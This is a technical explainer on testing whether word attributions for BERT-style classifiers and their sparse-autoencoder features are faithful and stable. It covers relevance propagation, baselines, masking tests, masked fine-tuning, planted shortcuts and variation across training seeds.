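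Relevance propagation works backwards. It starts with an amount of relevance at the output and passes it down layer by layer, giving more to the inputs that contributed more. Transformers complicate this because skip connections and attention both combine two sets of activations, and a simple rule would not keep the total constant. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) introduced rules that handle both. The method then combines the relevance $R$ of each attention weight with the gradient $\nabla A$ of the output with respect to that weight:

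$$\bar A^{(\ell)}=I+\operatorname{mean}_{\text{heads}}\big(\nabla A^{(\ell)}\odot R^{(\ell)}\big)^{+},\qquad C=\bar A^{(L)}\cdots\bar A^{(1)}$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying matching entries, the plus sign means setting negative values to zero, and the identity matrix $I$ accounts for the skip connection. For a feature at "superb" in layer 7, we would start from the feature's reading instead of the class score, multiply the matrices of the first seven layers, and take the word scores from the row for "superb".

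The paper points out that many earlier methods produced the same map whichever class the user asked about. This would be a worse problem for features, since one review can activate hundreds of them. However, the method discards negative values, so it can't show that a word like "not" reduced a feature's activation.

DecompX works forwards through the network, writing each token's vector as a sum of parts, one for each input token. If we hold the attention weights fixed, attention only adds up parts, and normalisation only rescales them. At a nonlinear function, DecompX multiplies every part by the function's ratio of output to input. In the earlier tanh example, this divides the output exactly as integrated gradients from a zero baseline does.

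This is convenient for features because a feature's reading is a weighted sum of the vector's coordinates, so applying the autoencoder's weights to each part gives the word scores directly, apart from the bias terms. However, because the attention weights are held fixed, a word like "not" will get too little credit if it matters mainly by changing where other tokens attend.

### What the baseline changes

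A baseline that looks empty can still produce much of the original output, as the MonoBERT experiment showed, and the attribution doesn't explain that part. The same can happen with a feature: if the praise feature has a reading of 2.0 for the review and 0.8 for the baseline, the word scores account for only 1.2 of the 2.0.

None of the common baselines is neutral for a BERT-style classifier. A zero vector is not the embedding of any token, so the network was never trained on it. [PAD] does appear in training, but the other tokens don't attend to it, so a baseline that lets them attend to it is also unfamiliar input. In pre-training, [MASK] comes to mean roughly "guess the word that belongs here", but ordinary fine-tuning does nothing to preserve that meaning.

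Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, compared eight versions of integrated gradients. The versions differed in the baseline (zeros or a mask or padding token), the number of steps (100 or 1,000) and the output being explained (probabilities or raw scores). Across the methods they tested, such details could significantly affect how well a method found the important words.

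It is best to calculate the feature's activation on each candidate baseline first and reject any baseline that activates it. Keeping the input's [CLS], [SEP] and position vectors in the baseline restricts the comparison to the words. If a word's rank changes a lot between two reasonable baselines, the attribution doesn't support a claim about that word.

### How far the methods agree on BERT

Different attribution methods can give the same word contradictory scores. Bastings and colleagues show a BERT classifier's prediction for a film-review sentence that contains the name "eastwood". Judged by gradient size, "eastwood" is the most important token in the sentence. Gradient times input and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to randomly altered copies of the text, give it the lowest score, and integrated gradients puts it in the middle. A developer who suspects that the classifier relies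 on actors' names could find evidence for or against this, depending on the method.

Wu and Ong (2021), in *On Explaining Your Explanations of BERT*, compared four methods on BERT classifiers for tweets, restaurant reviews and two sets of film reviews. The methods were the size of the gradient, gradient times input, relevance propagation (an older version than the one above) and attention tracing, which follows the attention weights back to the words and ignores everything else. They did not test integrated gradients.

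The masking test deleted words from correctly classified texts in order of their scores and measured how fast accuracy fell. The first three methods produced similar drops. Attention tracing did little better than deleting words at random, which makes sense because attention weights don't depend on which class we want to explain.

Attention tracing nevertheless gave consistent scores. Wu and Ong averaged each word's score within each dataset, and these averages correlated strongly across datasets for all four methods. Attention tracing's scores also correlated at 0.73 to 0.85 between two training runs. However, a method can be consistent because it always favours the same kinds of words, so consistency is poor evidence of faithfulness.

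All the scores in this comparison were unsigned, so a high score could mark a word that counted for or against the prediction. The effects of deleting both kinds of word may partly cancel out, which would make the methods look less accurate than they are. When linking features to words, it is better to keep the signs, because words that suppress a feature are part of the explanation.

### Preferences for certain words and positions

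An attribution method can also be biased toward certain words or positions for reasons unrelated to the task. To test for this, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained BERT and ModernBERT on random sequences of 20 tokens with random labels, so neither the words nor their positions could help predict the label. They trained each model ten times on each of three such datasets, applied six attribution methods and recorded which token ranked highest in each of 1,000 test texts.

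Without any bias, the top token should be equally likely to appear at each position. Kamp and colleagues measured the Jensen–Shannon distance from this even spread, where 0 means no bias and 1 is the maximum. They did the same for types of token. These are the averages over the six methods:

| Tokens in the texts | Position bias: BERT | Position bias: ModernBERT | Word bias: BERT | Word bias: ModernBERT |
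|---|---|---|---|---|
| "table", "the" and full stops | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Full stops and commas | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Assorted punctuation marks | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.29 |

ModernBERT had less position bias on average but more word bias. The plain gradient was usually the worst method for position bias. It scored 0.66 on full stops and commas with ModernBERT, compared with 0.07 for LIME.

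Some of this bias may be faithful, since a network trained on random labels still produces an output, and that output could depend more on the first token than on the tenth. But the methods disagreed about the same trained networks, so at least some of the bias must come from the methods. The method that differed most from the others was also furthest from an even spread in all six comparisons for position and in four of six for words.

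Kamp and colleagues then used real sentences, in a task to detect whether a text describes cause and effect. Each text combined three sentences of the same class, and the data included all six orders. BERT and ModernBERT both had F1 scores above 0.98. BERT's attributions were slightly biased towards the last sentence, especially in texts without any causal statement. ModernBERT's attributions were mostly more even, but for causal texts a version of SHAP (a method based on Shapley values) had a bias of 0.11, compared with 0.01 for LIME.

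The same check works for features. If we can reorder several sentences in a review without changing its meaning, the words linked to a feature should mostly stay the same when we do.

These biases are hard to diagnose. In *Benchmark Inflation*, Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024) wrote new questions to match TruthfulQA, a test of whether language models repeat common falsehoods. To find differences between the old and new questions, they trained BERT to tell them apart and applied integrated gradients. Full stops often received the highest scores, so they counted words and word pairs instead.

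The full stops could reflect a preference of the method, like those that Kamp and colleagues found, or they could be a faithful clue that BERT was counting answers. Each entry listed several possible answers, many of which ended in a full stop, and Haimes and colleagues advise matching the number of answers because this probably makes the two sets harder to tell apart. A high score for a full stop is consistent with both explanations. Feature attribution could help distinguish them, because a feature that grows with the number of answers would suggest counting.

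### Why masking misleads on an ordinary classifier

The masking test assumes that if an attribution is faithful, hiding its top-ranked words should change the output more than hiding random words. Two common versions are comprehensiveness, the drop in the predicted probability after removing the top-ranked words, and sufficiency, the drop after removing all the other words. To test an attribution for a feature, we would measure the drop in the feature's activation instead.

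These measures don't always detect a bad attribution. In the nonsense experiment, Kamp and colleagues found comprehensiveness and sufficiency close to zero for every method, including the heavily biased plain gradient. The networks had learned nothing useful, so removing words made almost no difference to the probability of the correct label. The measures may work better on a classifier that has learned its task, but we can conclude little from a comprehensiveness of zero until we know that *some* set of words can change the output.

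A more general problem is that masked inputs can differ greatly from the inputs used in training. Pre-training masks only a minority of the tokens and ordinary fine-tuning masks none, so fine-tuning does nothing to preserve the classifier's ability to handle masks. The test, however, may mask every token. DeBERTaV3 is probably even less suited to this test, since its main network was trained on few or no [MASK] tokens. When the prediction changes, the cause could be the loss of important evidence or an input too unlike the training data.

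In *Robust Infidelity*, Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023) show how much the response to masking can depend on the model. They ranked words with integrated gradients and replaced them one by one, in order of importance, until the predicted label changed. The fidelity score is 100 minus the average percentage of tokens they had to replace. If this score measured interpretability, we might expect two classifiers of similar accuracy to get similar scores.

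| Dataset | F1: BERT | F1: RoBERTa | Fidelity: BERT | Fidelity: RoBERTa | Label never changed: BERT | Label never changed: RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 91.0 | 92.0 | 49.1 | 45.5 | 35.0% | 35.5% |
| Wikipedia comments | 90.3 | 90.7 | 30.4 | 11.8 | 9.0% | 86.0% |
| Civil Comments | 83.6 | 83.0 | 10.3 | 5.0 | 88.0% | 94.0% |
| Climate tweets | 65.0 | 74.6 | 67.8 | 72.2 | 5.5% | 14.0% |

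On the Wikipedia comments, the two classifiers were almost equally accurate, but RoBERTa kept its label throughout the masking for 86% of the comments and BERT for only 9%. About 91% of the comments are harmless, and hiding words in a harmless comment shouldn't make it toxic. Yet BERT must have labelled most of the harmless ones toxic at some point. RoBERTa's low fidelity score therefore reflects the more sensible behaviour.

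Masking more words can also reverse the change in the output. In one favourable film review, masking "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" lowered the probability of "positive" from about 99% to 72%. Masking further words raised it again, to 95% when the only word left was "words".

Crothers and colleagues trace this behaviour to out-of-distribution inputs. They averaged the token vectors in the second-last layer and found that texts moved away from the rest of their dataset as more of their words were replaced. Film-review sentences, which averaged 12 tokens, were already far from the normal texts after two replacements. However, the experiment used [UNK], the token for unknown words, instead of [MASK]. The exact numbers might differ with [MASK] because the network was pre-trained on it, but fine-tuning would still have included hardly any of either token.

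They advise against comparing models in this way but still consider the measure meaningful for comparing explanations of the same model. That seems too generous, because two attribution methods hide different words, and one may produce stranger texts than the other. For example, a method that ranks full stops first would be tested on texts without sentence boundaries. Its score could be high because the classifier handles such texts badly, even if full stops hardly affect normal predictions.

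### Fine-tuning with masks

If the problem is that fine-tuning contains no masks, they can be added. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, call this masked fine-tuning. They leave half of each training batch unchanged. For each text in the other half, they draw a masking rate between 0 and 100% and mask that share of the tokens at random. On average, this masks about a quarter of all tokens, roughly twice the share masked in BERT's pre-training.

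The validation data also comes in two copies, one unmasked and one randomly masked, so that training doesn't stop before the model can handle both. Madsen and colleagues tested the procedure on RoBERTa-base and RoBERTa-large with 16 datasets for tasks including sentiment, paraphrase, medical diagnosis and question answering, and trained each model five times.

Masked fine-tuning did not lower performance on ordinary texts. Its clearest benefit appeared on completely masked texts, which contain no information except their length. On these, a sensible classifier should do about as well as always picking the most common class. Masked fine-tuning matched that baseline, while ordinary fine-tuning did worse. Masking the whole batch instead of half made training unstable and lowered performance on normal texts. Even with half the batch masked, fine-tuning could take around twice as many passes over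 the data, and with RoBERTa-large it sometimes failed on two artificial question-answering datasets, in up to three of five runs.

Good accuracy on masked texts doesn't prove that the network treats them as normal, so Madsen and colleagues added a statistical check:

1. Run the validation texts, masked in the same random way as in training, through the classifier. Record how its internal activations are distributed.
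2. Mask the test texts in the order that the attribution gives.
3. For each test text, calculate how unusual its activations are compared with the recorded distributions, and combine the results into a single p-value.
4. If the p-value for the whole test set falls below 5%, treat the masked texts as out of distribution.

The second step is important because training masks words at random, while the test masks words selected by attribution. Even a large number of random masks might not include one that hides all the adjectives in a review.

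Only masked fine-tuning passed this check consistently. It still failed on a few datasets when every token was masked, probably because so few of the comparison texts had masking rates near 100%. Ordinary fine-tuning did better than expected on a dataset of yes-or-no questions with only 7,542 training examples, which Madsen and colleagues suspect was too small for the model to forget [MASK] completely. Passing the check does not prove that an input is in distribution, because the check may miss the difference.

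The test masks tokens recursively. It masks the highest-scoring 10%, for example, recalculates the scores on the masked text, masks the next 10%, and continues until every token is masked. Recalculating matters because words, like features, can substitute for each other, so "brilliant" may become essential once "superb" is masked.

Accuracy falls as more words are masked, and masking guided by a faithful attribution should produce a lower accuracy curve than random masking. The score is the area between the two curves, as a percentage of the area for an ideal explanation that immediately reduces accuracy to the fully masked level. These are the results for all nine measures on RoBERTa-base. The bAbI-2 dataset contains artificial questions about short stories.

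| Measure | SST-2 | bAbI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, Euclidean length | 40.4 | 96.3 |
| Gradient, sum of absolute values | 40.3 | 96.3 |
| Gradient times input, signed | −12.2 | 65.7 |
| Gradient times input, absolute | 23.5 | 92.0 |
| Integrated gradients, signed | 105.6 | 136.3 |
| Integrated gradients, absolute | 45.3 | 98.3 |
| Masking one word at a time, signed | 171.3 | 136.0 |
| Masking one word at a time, absolute | 54.9 | 96.3 |
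| Beam search | 187.3 | 139.2 |

Signed measures can exceed 100 because they remove only the evidence for a class, which may push the classifier to the opposite label. They are therefore hard to compare with absolute measures. Signed gradient times input was worse than random on SST-2, but signed integrated gradients did well. The only difference is that integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path instead of using it at a single point, so averaging evidently matters a lot here.

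Methods that mask words were the most faithful, and Madsen and colleagues report consistent results across the 16 datasets. These methods did well partly because of how the test works. Beam search looks for the order of masking that lowers performance most, which is what the test measures, and masking one word at a time uses the same intervention as the test. Their success shows that masking a few words predicts the effect of masking more of them, but not that these methods would also be best at predicting the effect of rewording the text.

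### What masked fine-tuning leaves open

Madsen and colleagues argue that masked fine-tuning also makes explanations more faithful. They couldn't test this directly because masked inputs are out of distribution for an ordinary classifier, so running the same masking test on one would give an invalid result. Instead, they compare their scores with those from an older method that retrains the model. On SST-2, absolute integrated gradients scored 45.3 with masked fine-tuning and 32.9 with retraining. These scores come from different models and different tests, so they can't show whether masked fine-tuning makes explanations more faithful.

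The procedure also explains a classifier trained differently from an ordinary fine-tuned one. Training on texts with half their words missing may well teach a network to rely on more words. Evidence about this network doesn't automatically apply to a deployed classifier that had ordinary fine-tuning, even if both started from the same pre-trained checkpoint. The simplest solution is to deploy the version trained with masking, since it is just as accurate. But someone has to decide this before training, and it doesn't help with a classifier already in use.

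Masked fine-tuning prepares the classifier for masks, but not the sparse autoencoder. If the autoencoder was trained only on complete texts, masked texts will produce activations unlike those it was trained on, and a feature may switch off for that reason alone. The autoencoder should therefore be trained on the same mixture of masked and unmasked texts as the classifier, and its reconstruction error is worth checking separately at low and high masking rates.

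### Retraining, filling gaps and planting shortcuts

The older method, ROAR (remove and retrain), handles masking by training a new classifier on texts without the supposedly important words. If its accuracy falls more than after random masking, the words were important. ROAR would take 450 training runs to test nine attribution methods at ten masking levels with five seeds, while masked fine-tuning needs only five.

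Retraining on masked text can also leak the label. If an attribution for the correct label picks adjectives in positive reviews and the word "not" in negative ones, a new classifier could learn to tell the reviews apart by the positions of the masks. Redundancy is also a problem because removing "superb" doesn't reduce accuracy if the new classifier can learn from "brilliant". Recalculating the scores after each round of masking solves this, but the result still describes what another network can learn from the data rather than what the original classifier does with a review.

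Filling the gaps with real words avoids unfamiliar inputs without any retraining. The pre-trained checkpoint already knows how to suggest words for a gap, so we can replace the hidden word with each plausible candidate $w$ and average the feature's readings:

$$\Delta=r(x)-\sum_w P(w\mid\text{rest of the text})\;r(x_w)$$

Here $x_w$ is the text with $w$ in the gap. Suppose the praise feature has a reading of 2.0 for "the acting is superb". The checkpoint assigns the gap a probability of 50% for "great", 30% for "good" and 20% for "terrible", and the readings with these words are 1.8, 1.2 and 0. Their probability-weighted average is 1.26, so "superb" gets a score of only 0.74. The score is low because the rest of the sentence already makes praise likely according to the checkpoint, so it doesn't show that the feature hardly depends on the word.

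Filling gaps therefore measures what a word adds to its context, which is a reasonable but different question. It also works best when few words are missing. With 80% of a review gone, the checkpoint has to generate most of the text and may add opinions the reviewer never expressed. For an ordinary classifier that nobody can retrain, filling one gap at a time is still probably safer than using [MASK].

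Planted shortcuts have a known right answer, which the other tests lack. Bastings and colleagues add artificial tokens to a dataset so that the tokens determine the label. In the simplest version, one token always means class 0 and another always means class 1. In a harder version, these tokens determine the label only if a third token is also present. In another, the order of two tokens determines the label. The altered examples make each dataset 20% larger. In the harder versions, some ordinary texts also contain one of the tokens, with no effect on the label.

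We can confirm that the classifier uses the shortcut if it is almost perfect on new texts that contain the shortcut and a classifier trained on the original data does no better than chance on them. In experiments with film reviews and toxic comments, BERT classifiers trained on data with the shortcut reached at least 99.7% accuracy on these texts, compared with 50% for those trained on the original data. Training with the shortcut lowered accuracy on normal texts by only 0.2 to 0.6 points. A faithful attribution should therefore rank the planted tokens first.

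Bastings and colleagues found that some of the most popular versions of the attribution methods did poorly even on simple shortcuts, while one that others had considered too simplistic worked remarkably well for BERT. This is strong evidence about those shortcuts because it doesn't depend on masking, but it's less clear how well it generalises. Madsen and colleagues object that faithfulness varies with the model and the task, so a method that works on the altered classifier may fail on the real one.

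Another reason for caution with BERT-style classifiers is that planted tokens may be easier for an attribution method to detect than real evidence. The planted tokens are new to the vocabulary, so the network learns about them entirely during fine-tuning, and they have only one use. For a real word such as "superb", the network also draws on what it learned about the word and its contexts during pre-training.

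### Interventions that training supports

The definition of a faithful attribution in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why these tests give different kinds of evidence. The paper, which describes an 8-billion-parameter generative model that the company Guide Labs trained to be interpretable, sets two conditions. The scores must predict the effect of an intervention to within a stated tolerance (agreement), and training must have prepared the model for that kind of intervention (validity).

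Agreement is stricter than the usual masking test, which only requires the attribution to rank words better than random. Suppose an attribution gives "superb" 1.3 and "acting" 0.5, so masking both should lower the praise feature's reading by 1.8. If the reading falls by 1.1, the error is 0.7, even though these may be the two words that matter most to the feature. Integrated gradients with an all-[MASK] baseline guarantees agreement only when we mask every word.

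Masking words in the input to an ordinary classifier fails the validity condition, which masked fine-tuning was designed to meet. Filling the gaps with other words comes close to meeting it when the completed texts resemble the training data. Retraining avoids the problem by changing the classifier, so it does not test agreement with the original one.

The definition also covers interventions on features, where masked fine-tuning does not solve the problem. For edits to a concept inside the network, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues require values within the range observed in training or sampled during it. Setting a sparse feature to zero technically meets this requirement, but it can still produce a combination of features that never occurred in training. Dropout, which sets random coordinates to zero during training, offers little help because a feature is a direction across many coordinates.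 In an explanation that links words to a feature and that feature to the margin, the second link can therefore be less well supported than the first.

The definition comes from a company with an interest in models built this way, and Andreas Madsen worked on both this paper and masked fine-tuning. Taken literally, the definition would disqualify nearly every explanation of an existing classifier. It is more useful as a reason to treat some evidence with caution than as a rule for discarding it. A result from an unsupported intervention can still be right, especially if different interventions lead to the same conclusion.

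### Testing the words behind a feature

The experiments above on masking, bias and planted shortcuts all scored words by their contribution to the classifier's output, not to an internal feature, so their rankings of the methods may not hold for features. Dugan and colleagues came closer with their rewriting test, but they worked with a generative model and judged the result mainly by the change in their detector's score.

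The masking test is easy to adapt to a single feature. After masked fine-tuning, we rank the words for that feature, mask them recursively and record the feature's activation instead of accuracy. Random masking is a necessary comparison, but as with ablation, other features active in the same review make a better control. If masking the top three words lowers the activation of the acting-praise feature by 1.5 and that of the plot-complaint feature by 0.1, the words are specific to the acting-praise feature. If it lowers both by 1.5, the masking has probably just damaged the text.

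Planted shortcuts could test the whole method. After training a classifier with a planted pair of tokens, we would look for a feature that responds to the pair, check that its word scores identify both tokens, and remove the feature to see whether accuracy on the planted texts drops to chance. If a step failed, we would know which part of the method went wrong.

When features are measured at individual tokens, the token's own word needs separate treatment because masking it is less informative than masking the other words. Masking "superb" changes the starting point for everything the network calculates at that position, so nearly every feature there will change. If a feature at "superb" represents praise for the acting, masking "acting" should weaken it, although the classifier may recover the missing word from the context. Replacing "acting" with "scenery" prevents this and leaves a normal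 sentence. If the feature stays just as active after the replacement, it represents praise in general, and its description is too narrow.

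## Checking whether the explanation survives retraining

The tests so far apply to a single trained classifier. Fine-tuning the same checkpoint on the same data with a different random seed may produce a classifier that is just as accurate but relies on different evidence. An explanation that is faithful to one classifier may be wrong for the other.

### One checkpoint, many classifiers

The seed determines the starting weights of the new part of the head, the order of the training texts, and which coordinates dropout sets to zero at each step. Many settings of the weights fit the training labels about equally well, and the seed affects which one training reaches. Two classifiers trained with different seeds can both be 95% accurate and still disagree on up to 10% of texts, and even where they agree, they may do so for different reasons.

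Researchers first treated this as a problem of unreliable accuracy. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020), in *On the Stability of Fine-Tuning BERT*, fine-tuned BERT-large with 25 seeds on each of several small datasets. With the original recipe, some runs did no better than always choosing the most common class. In these failed runs, the gradients nearly vanished in the lower layers. Mosbach and colleagues largely solved the problem by restoring a correction that keeps the optimiser's early steps small, and by making 20 passes over the data instead of 3. On CoLA, the standard deviation across seeds fell from 25.6 points to 1.8. (BERT-base had not shown the instability in the first place.)

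On RTE, a small dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy still varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 2.7 points. Runs with almost the same training loss differed noticeably in accuracy on new texts. So even successful runs produce classifiers that behave differently, and their explanations may differ too.

### Explanations from 200 training runs

In *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026) fine-tuned 200 classifiers for each task. They used RoBERTa-base for English and CamemBERT-base, which has the same architecture, for French. They selected classifiers whose accuracies did not differ significantly, and explained only texts that all of them labelled the same way. They computed word scores with relevance propagation, which is deterministic, so any variation in a text's scores had to come from the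 classifiers.

With $s_i$ for the word scores from classifier $i$ out of $m$, they measured stability as

$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathrm{corr}\Big(s_i,\ \frac1{m-1}\sum_{j\neq i}s_j\Big)$$

This is the average correlation between each explanation and the mean of the others. Identical explanations score 1 and unrelated ones about 0.

The simplest task used 10,000 sentences of ten words, with "John" in one class and "James" in the other. All 100 selected classifiers were perfectly accurate, and their explanations agreed almost perfectly, with nearly all the relevance on the name. Shuffling the words in each sentence lowered the agreement slightly.

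Loncour and colleagues then replaced "James" with a random word, so that only the absence of "John" marked the second class. The classifiers could still learn the task perfectly, but agreement on texts without "John" dropped to about 0.7.

That figure overstates how similar the explanations are, because averaging removes much of the variation between individual classifiers. If every pair of explanations has a correlation of $r$, each explanation's correlation with the mean of many others is about $\sqrt r$. A score of 0.7 therefore corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.5 between two classifiers' explanations.

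### When the evidence is an absence

Relevance propagation can only score words in the text. Here the evidence is a word that isn't there, so the method has to assign the relevance to other words. In an example from Loncour and colleagues, the highest averages seem to fall on words at the beginning and end of the sentence and around the replaced word. Some of the remaining agreement may therefore reflect a shared bias toward certain positions rather than agreement about the evidence.

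Internal features can better account for what is missing from a text if we choose the right baseline. Suppose a feature for "John" has an activation $a$ of 1 when the name is present and 0 otherwise, and the margin for the "John" class is $4a-2$. A text without the name has a margin of −2. If we measure the feature from zero, it contributes nothing and the constant accounts for the whole margin. If we measure it from its average of 0.5, it contributes −2, and the explanation can include the name's absence. The same applies to a toxicity classifier, where the main evidence that a comment is harmless may be that it contains no insults.

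### Real texts

Loncour and colleagues also compared two realistic tasks: separating astrophysics abstracts from number theory abstracts, and separating French news reports from opinion pieces. Accuracy was 99.8% on the abstracts and around 96% on the press articles. Stability differed significantly between the tasks, and they suggest that the abstracts are easier to explain consistently because the two subjects have such distinct vocabularies. But the tasks also differ in language and model, and the press articles are more than twice as long. Wu and Ong found that scores for longer sentences were less consistent between training runs, so length could explain part of the gap.

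The press articles come from an earlier study, *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models* (Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues, 2024; first published in French in 2023), which also fine-tuned CamemBERT 200 times. For two short news texts, the correlation between explanations from different classifiers was only 0.15 and 0.39. Keeping only the 100 most accurate classifiers, whose accuracies were within 1.2 points of each other, hardly changed this (0.15 and 0.42). These are correlations between individual explanations, so comparing them with the newer measure requires the square-root rule, which gives roughly 0.39 and 0.63. Both are well below the agreement on the "John" sentences.

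The differences would matter to a reader. For one article about a parliamentary motion, the explanations from seeds 1 and 2 highlighted punctuation, conjunctions and quotation marks, while the explanation from seed 3 highlighted political actors, such as "parties", "government" and "the European Union". All three classifiers labelled the article correctly, so a reader can't use accuracy to choose between the explanations.

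The correlations come from a small sample of two texts. However, both studies excluded texts on which the classifiers disagreed, and explanations of those borderline cases may vary even more.

### Comparison with an untrained head

High agreement between seeds isn't necessarily reassuring either. In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of classifiers that differed only in the head's starting weights. They used four datasets and four encoders (BERT, RoBERTa and a smaller version of each). For each text, they took the top 25% of tokens from each classifier and divided the number of tokens in both sets by the number in either set. Two random selections would score about 14%.

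They then replaced one trained classifier's head with random weights and repeated the comparison. These are the averages over all 16 combinations of dataset and encoder:

| Attribution method | Two trained classifiers | Trained and untrained head |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient size | 68% | 69% |
| Gradient size averaged over noisy copies | 67% | 64% |
| Integrated gradients | 56% | 50% |
| SHAP | 65% | 29% |

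With the gradient methods, explanations from a classifier with a random head matched those from the trained classifier almost as well as explanations from a second trained classifier did. Zafar and colleagues treat this as a failure of the methods, but the "untrained" model kept its encoder, and fine-tuning had changed at most the last two encoder layers. The gradient scores were also unsigned and may largely reflect which tokens the encoder is sensitive to, whatever the task.

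Explanations from different seeds can agree because the classifiers started from the same checkpoint, rather than because they learned the same thing from the labels. A stability check should therefore include a classifier with a random head for comparison. The masking test needs the same comparison because SHAP scores can do well on it even when the head has learned nothing. On film reviews, masking 26% of the tokens changed the label given by BERT with a random head when SHAP chose the order, compared with 49% when the order was random.

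When two trained classifiers get different explanations, the classifiers themselves may differ. Zafar and colleagues call their pairs almost functionally equivalent because they agreed on 88–98% of labels, but classifiers that assign the same labels can have different margins and use different evidence. For one positive review, the top six tokens of two trained classifiers had only "at" and "yarn" in common, yet both lists could be faithful.

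### The attribution impossibility theorem

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, argue that some of this disagreement is unavoidable. Their theorem concerns rankings of input variables by average importance across a dataset. It uses three definitions:

- A ranking is **faithful** to a model if it follows the order of the attribution scores for that model.
- It is **stable** if it is the same for every model.
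- It is **complete** if it places one variable above the other in every pair, with no ties. (This is unrelated to the completeness of integrated gradients or ConceptSHAP.)

The main premise, called the Rashomon property, is that for any two variables in a correlated group, one model scores the first higher and another scores the second higher. No ranking can then be faithful, stable and complete at once. If one classifier scores "superb" above "brilliant" and another does the opposite, a complete ranking must order the two words and a stable ranking must keep that order for both classifiers, so the ranking is unfaithful to one of them.

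The proof is sound, and Caraker and colleagues verified it with a computer proof checker. But its conclusion depends almost entirely on the premise, which they derive for correlated variables that the training procedure treats symmetrically. BERT doesn't treat words symmetrically, because every run starts from the same pre-trained embeddings, in which "superb" and "brilliant" already differ. Every seed might therefore favour the same word. Checking the premise for a BERT classifier requires comparing trained models.

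Caraker and colleagues show with loan data that correlation alone isn't enough to make rankings flip. All three correlated pairs of variables kept their order across retraining because one variable in each pair was clearly more important. The theorem also doesn't rule out faithfully explaining a single classifier or reporting a tie.

In their transformer experiments, Caraker and colleagues used DistilBERT and ranked words by the attention they received. They made ten variants by adding random noise to the attention weights, and 88% of neighbouring word pairs changed order in more than 10% of the variants. Fine-tuning on film reviews with five seeds gave a much lower figure, 14.5%, which stayed the same when training ran for three passes instead of one. With only five runs, a different order in one run is enough to pass the 10% threshold. They describe these results as "preliminary evidence,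 not a formal extension" of the theorem, which is fair. Attention weights are a poor guide to the evidence for a particular class, so a change in their order needn't mean that the classifier relies on different evidence.

### Finding the cause of a disagreement

Explanations can disagree because the attribution method is noisy or inaccurate, because the classifiers divide the work differently among redundant words or features, or because they rely on different kinds of evidence. Zafar and colleagues suggest redundancy as a possible cause of their results but did not test it. Here is a way to separate the three, using classifiers of similar accuracy and texts that they label the same way:

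1. Repeat the attribution several times on each classifier without retraining it. Any variation is noise from the method. A deterministic method will show none, but its settings, such as the number of steps in integrated gradients, still need checking.
2. In every classifier, remove the same high-scoring words or features one at a time and measure the change in the margin. If the measured effects agree but the attribution scores don't, the method is inaccurate.
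3. If the measured effects disagree, remove whole groups that could substitute for each other, such as all the praise in a review. If the group effects agree, redundancy explains the disagreement.
4. If the group effects disagree as well, the classifiers rely on different evidence.

The protocol in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) makes the first step quantitative. It uses separate seeds for training and for the sampling in the attribution method, and varies one while holding the other fixed. With several repeats for each classifier, we can then subtract the noise:

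$$\sigma^2_{\text{training}}=\mathrm{Var}(\text{classifier averages})-\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}{\text{repeats}}$$

Suppose the score for "superb" has a variance of 0.05 between repeats on the same classifier, and the classifiers' average scores over five repeats each have a variance of 0.21. The variation between repeats contributes 0.05 / 5 = 0.01 of that 0.21, so the variance due to training is 0.20. A single explanation has a variance of 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25, and training accounts for 80% of it.

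Caraker and colleagues made a similar comparison on tabular data with a sampling-based version of SHAP. When they repeated the attribution on a fixed network, 11% of variable pairs were unstable, and using more samples reduced this to 4%. Across 20 retrained networks, 87% were unstable, so sampling noise could explain only a small part of the disagreement.

The later steps are easiest to see with invented numbers. Three classifiers give a favourable review the same margin, and we measure how much the margin falls when we replace words of praise with neutral ones:

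| Classifier | Without "superb" | Without "brilliant" | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| B | 1.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

A and B rank the words in opposite orders but depend equally on the praise as a whole. C reaches the same margin while barely depending on the praise, so it must rely on something else.

Researchers should fix the groups before looking at the results. Otherwise, they can always enlarge a group until the classifiers agree, since removing the entire text leaves every classifier with no evidence. They should also use ordinary words as replacements where possible, because classifiers trained with different seeds may react differently to [MASK].

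To find out which random choice causes the disagreement, we can vary the head's starting weights, the data order and dropout separately, as *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) recommends.

### Matching features across seeds

Repeating the check for internal features is harder because, unlike words, they have no names that stay the same from one dictionary to another. Two features probably represent the same property if they respond to the same texts, so we can match them by their activations:

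1. Run the same held-out texts through both classifiers and record every feature's activation at the same layer and token positions.
2. Correlate each feature in one dictionary with each feature in the other. With 6,144 features per dictionary, this gives about 38 million correlations, which a graphics card can calculate quickly.
3. Choose the one-to-one matching with the highest total correlation, then recalculate the correlations of the matched pairs on new texts.
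4. Remove each matched feature from its own classifier and compare the changes in the margin.

New texts are necessary because the best of thousands of correlations will look good by chance. With 1,000 independent texts and normally distributed activations, the best of 6,144 unrelated features would have a correlation of about 0.13. The best correlation can be far higher for sparse features, since two rare features may each be active on only one text, and it may be the same one. It is therefore best to leave out very rare features or test them on many more texts.

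A sparse autoencoder's features also depend on its own random seed, so we need to compare two autoencoders trained on the *same* classifier. If 70% of features have a good match in that comparison and 65% have one between classifiers, most of the mismatches between classifiers probably come from the autoencoder. A feature with no match may also have been split in two, or the other classifier may represent it even though that classifier's autoencoder didn't learn it. A linear probe trained to predict the feature's activation from the other classifier's activations can detect both cases.

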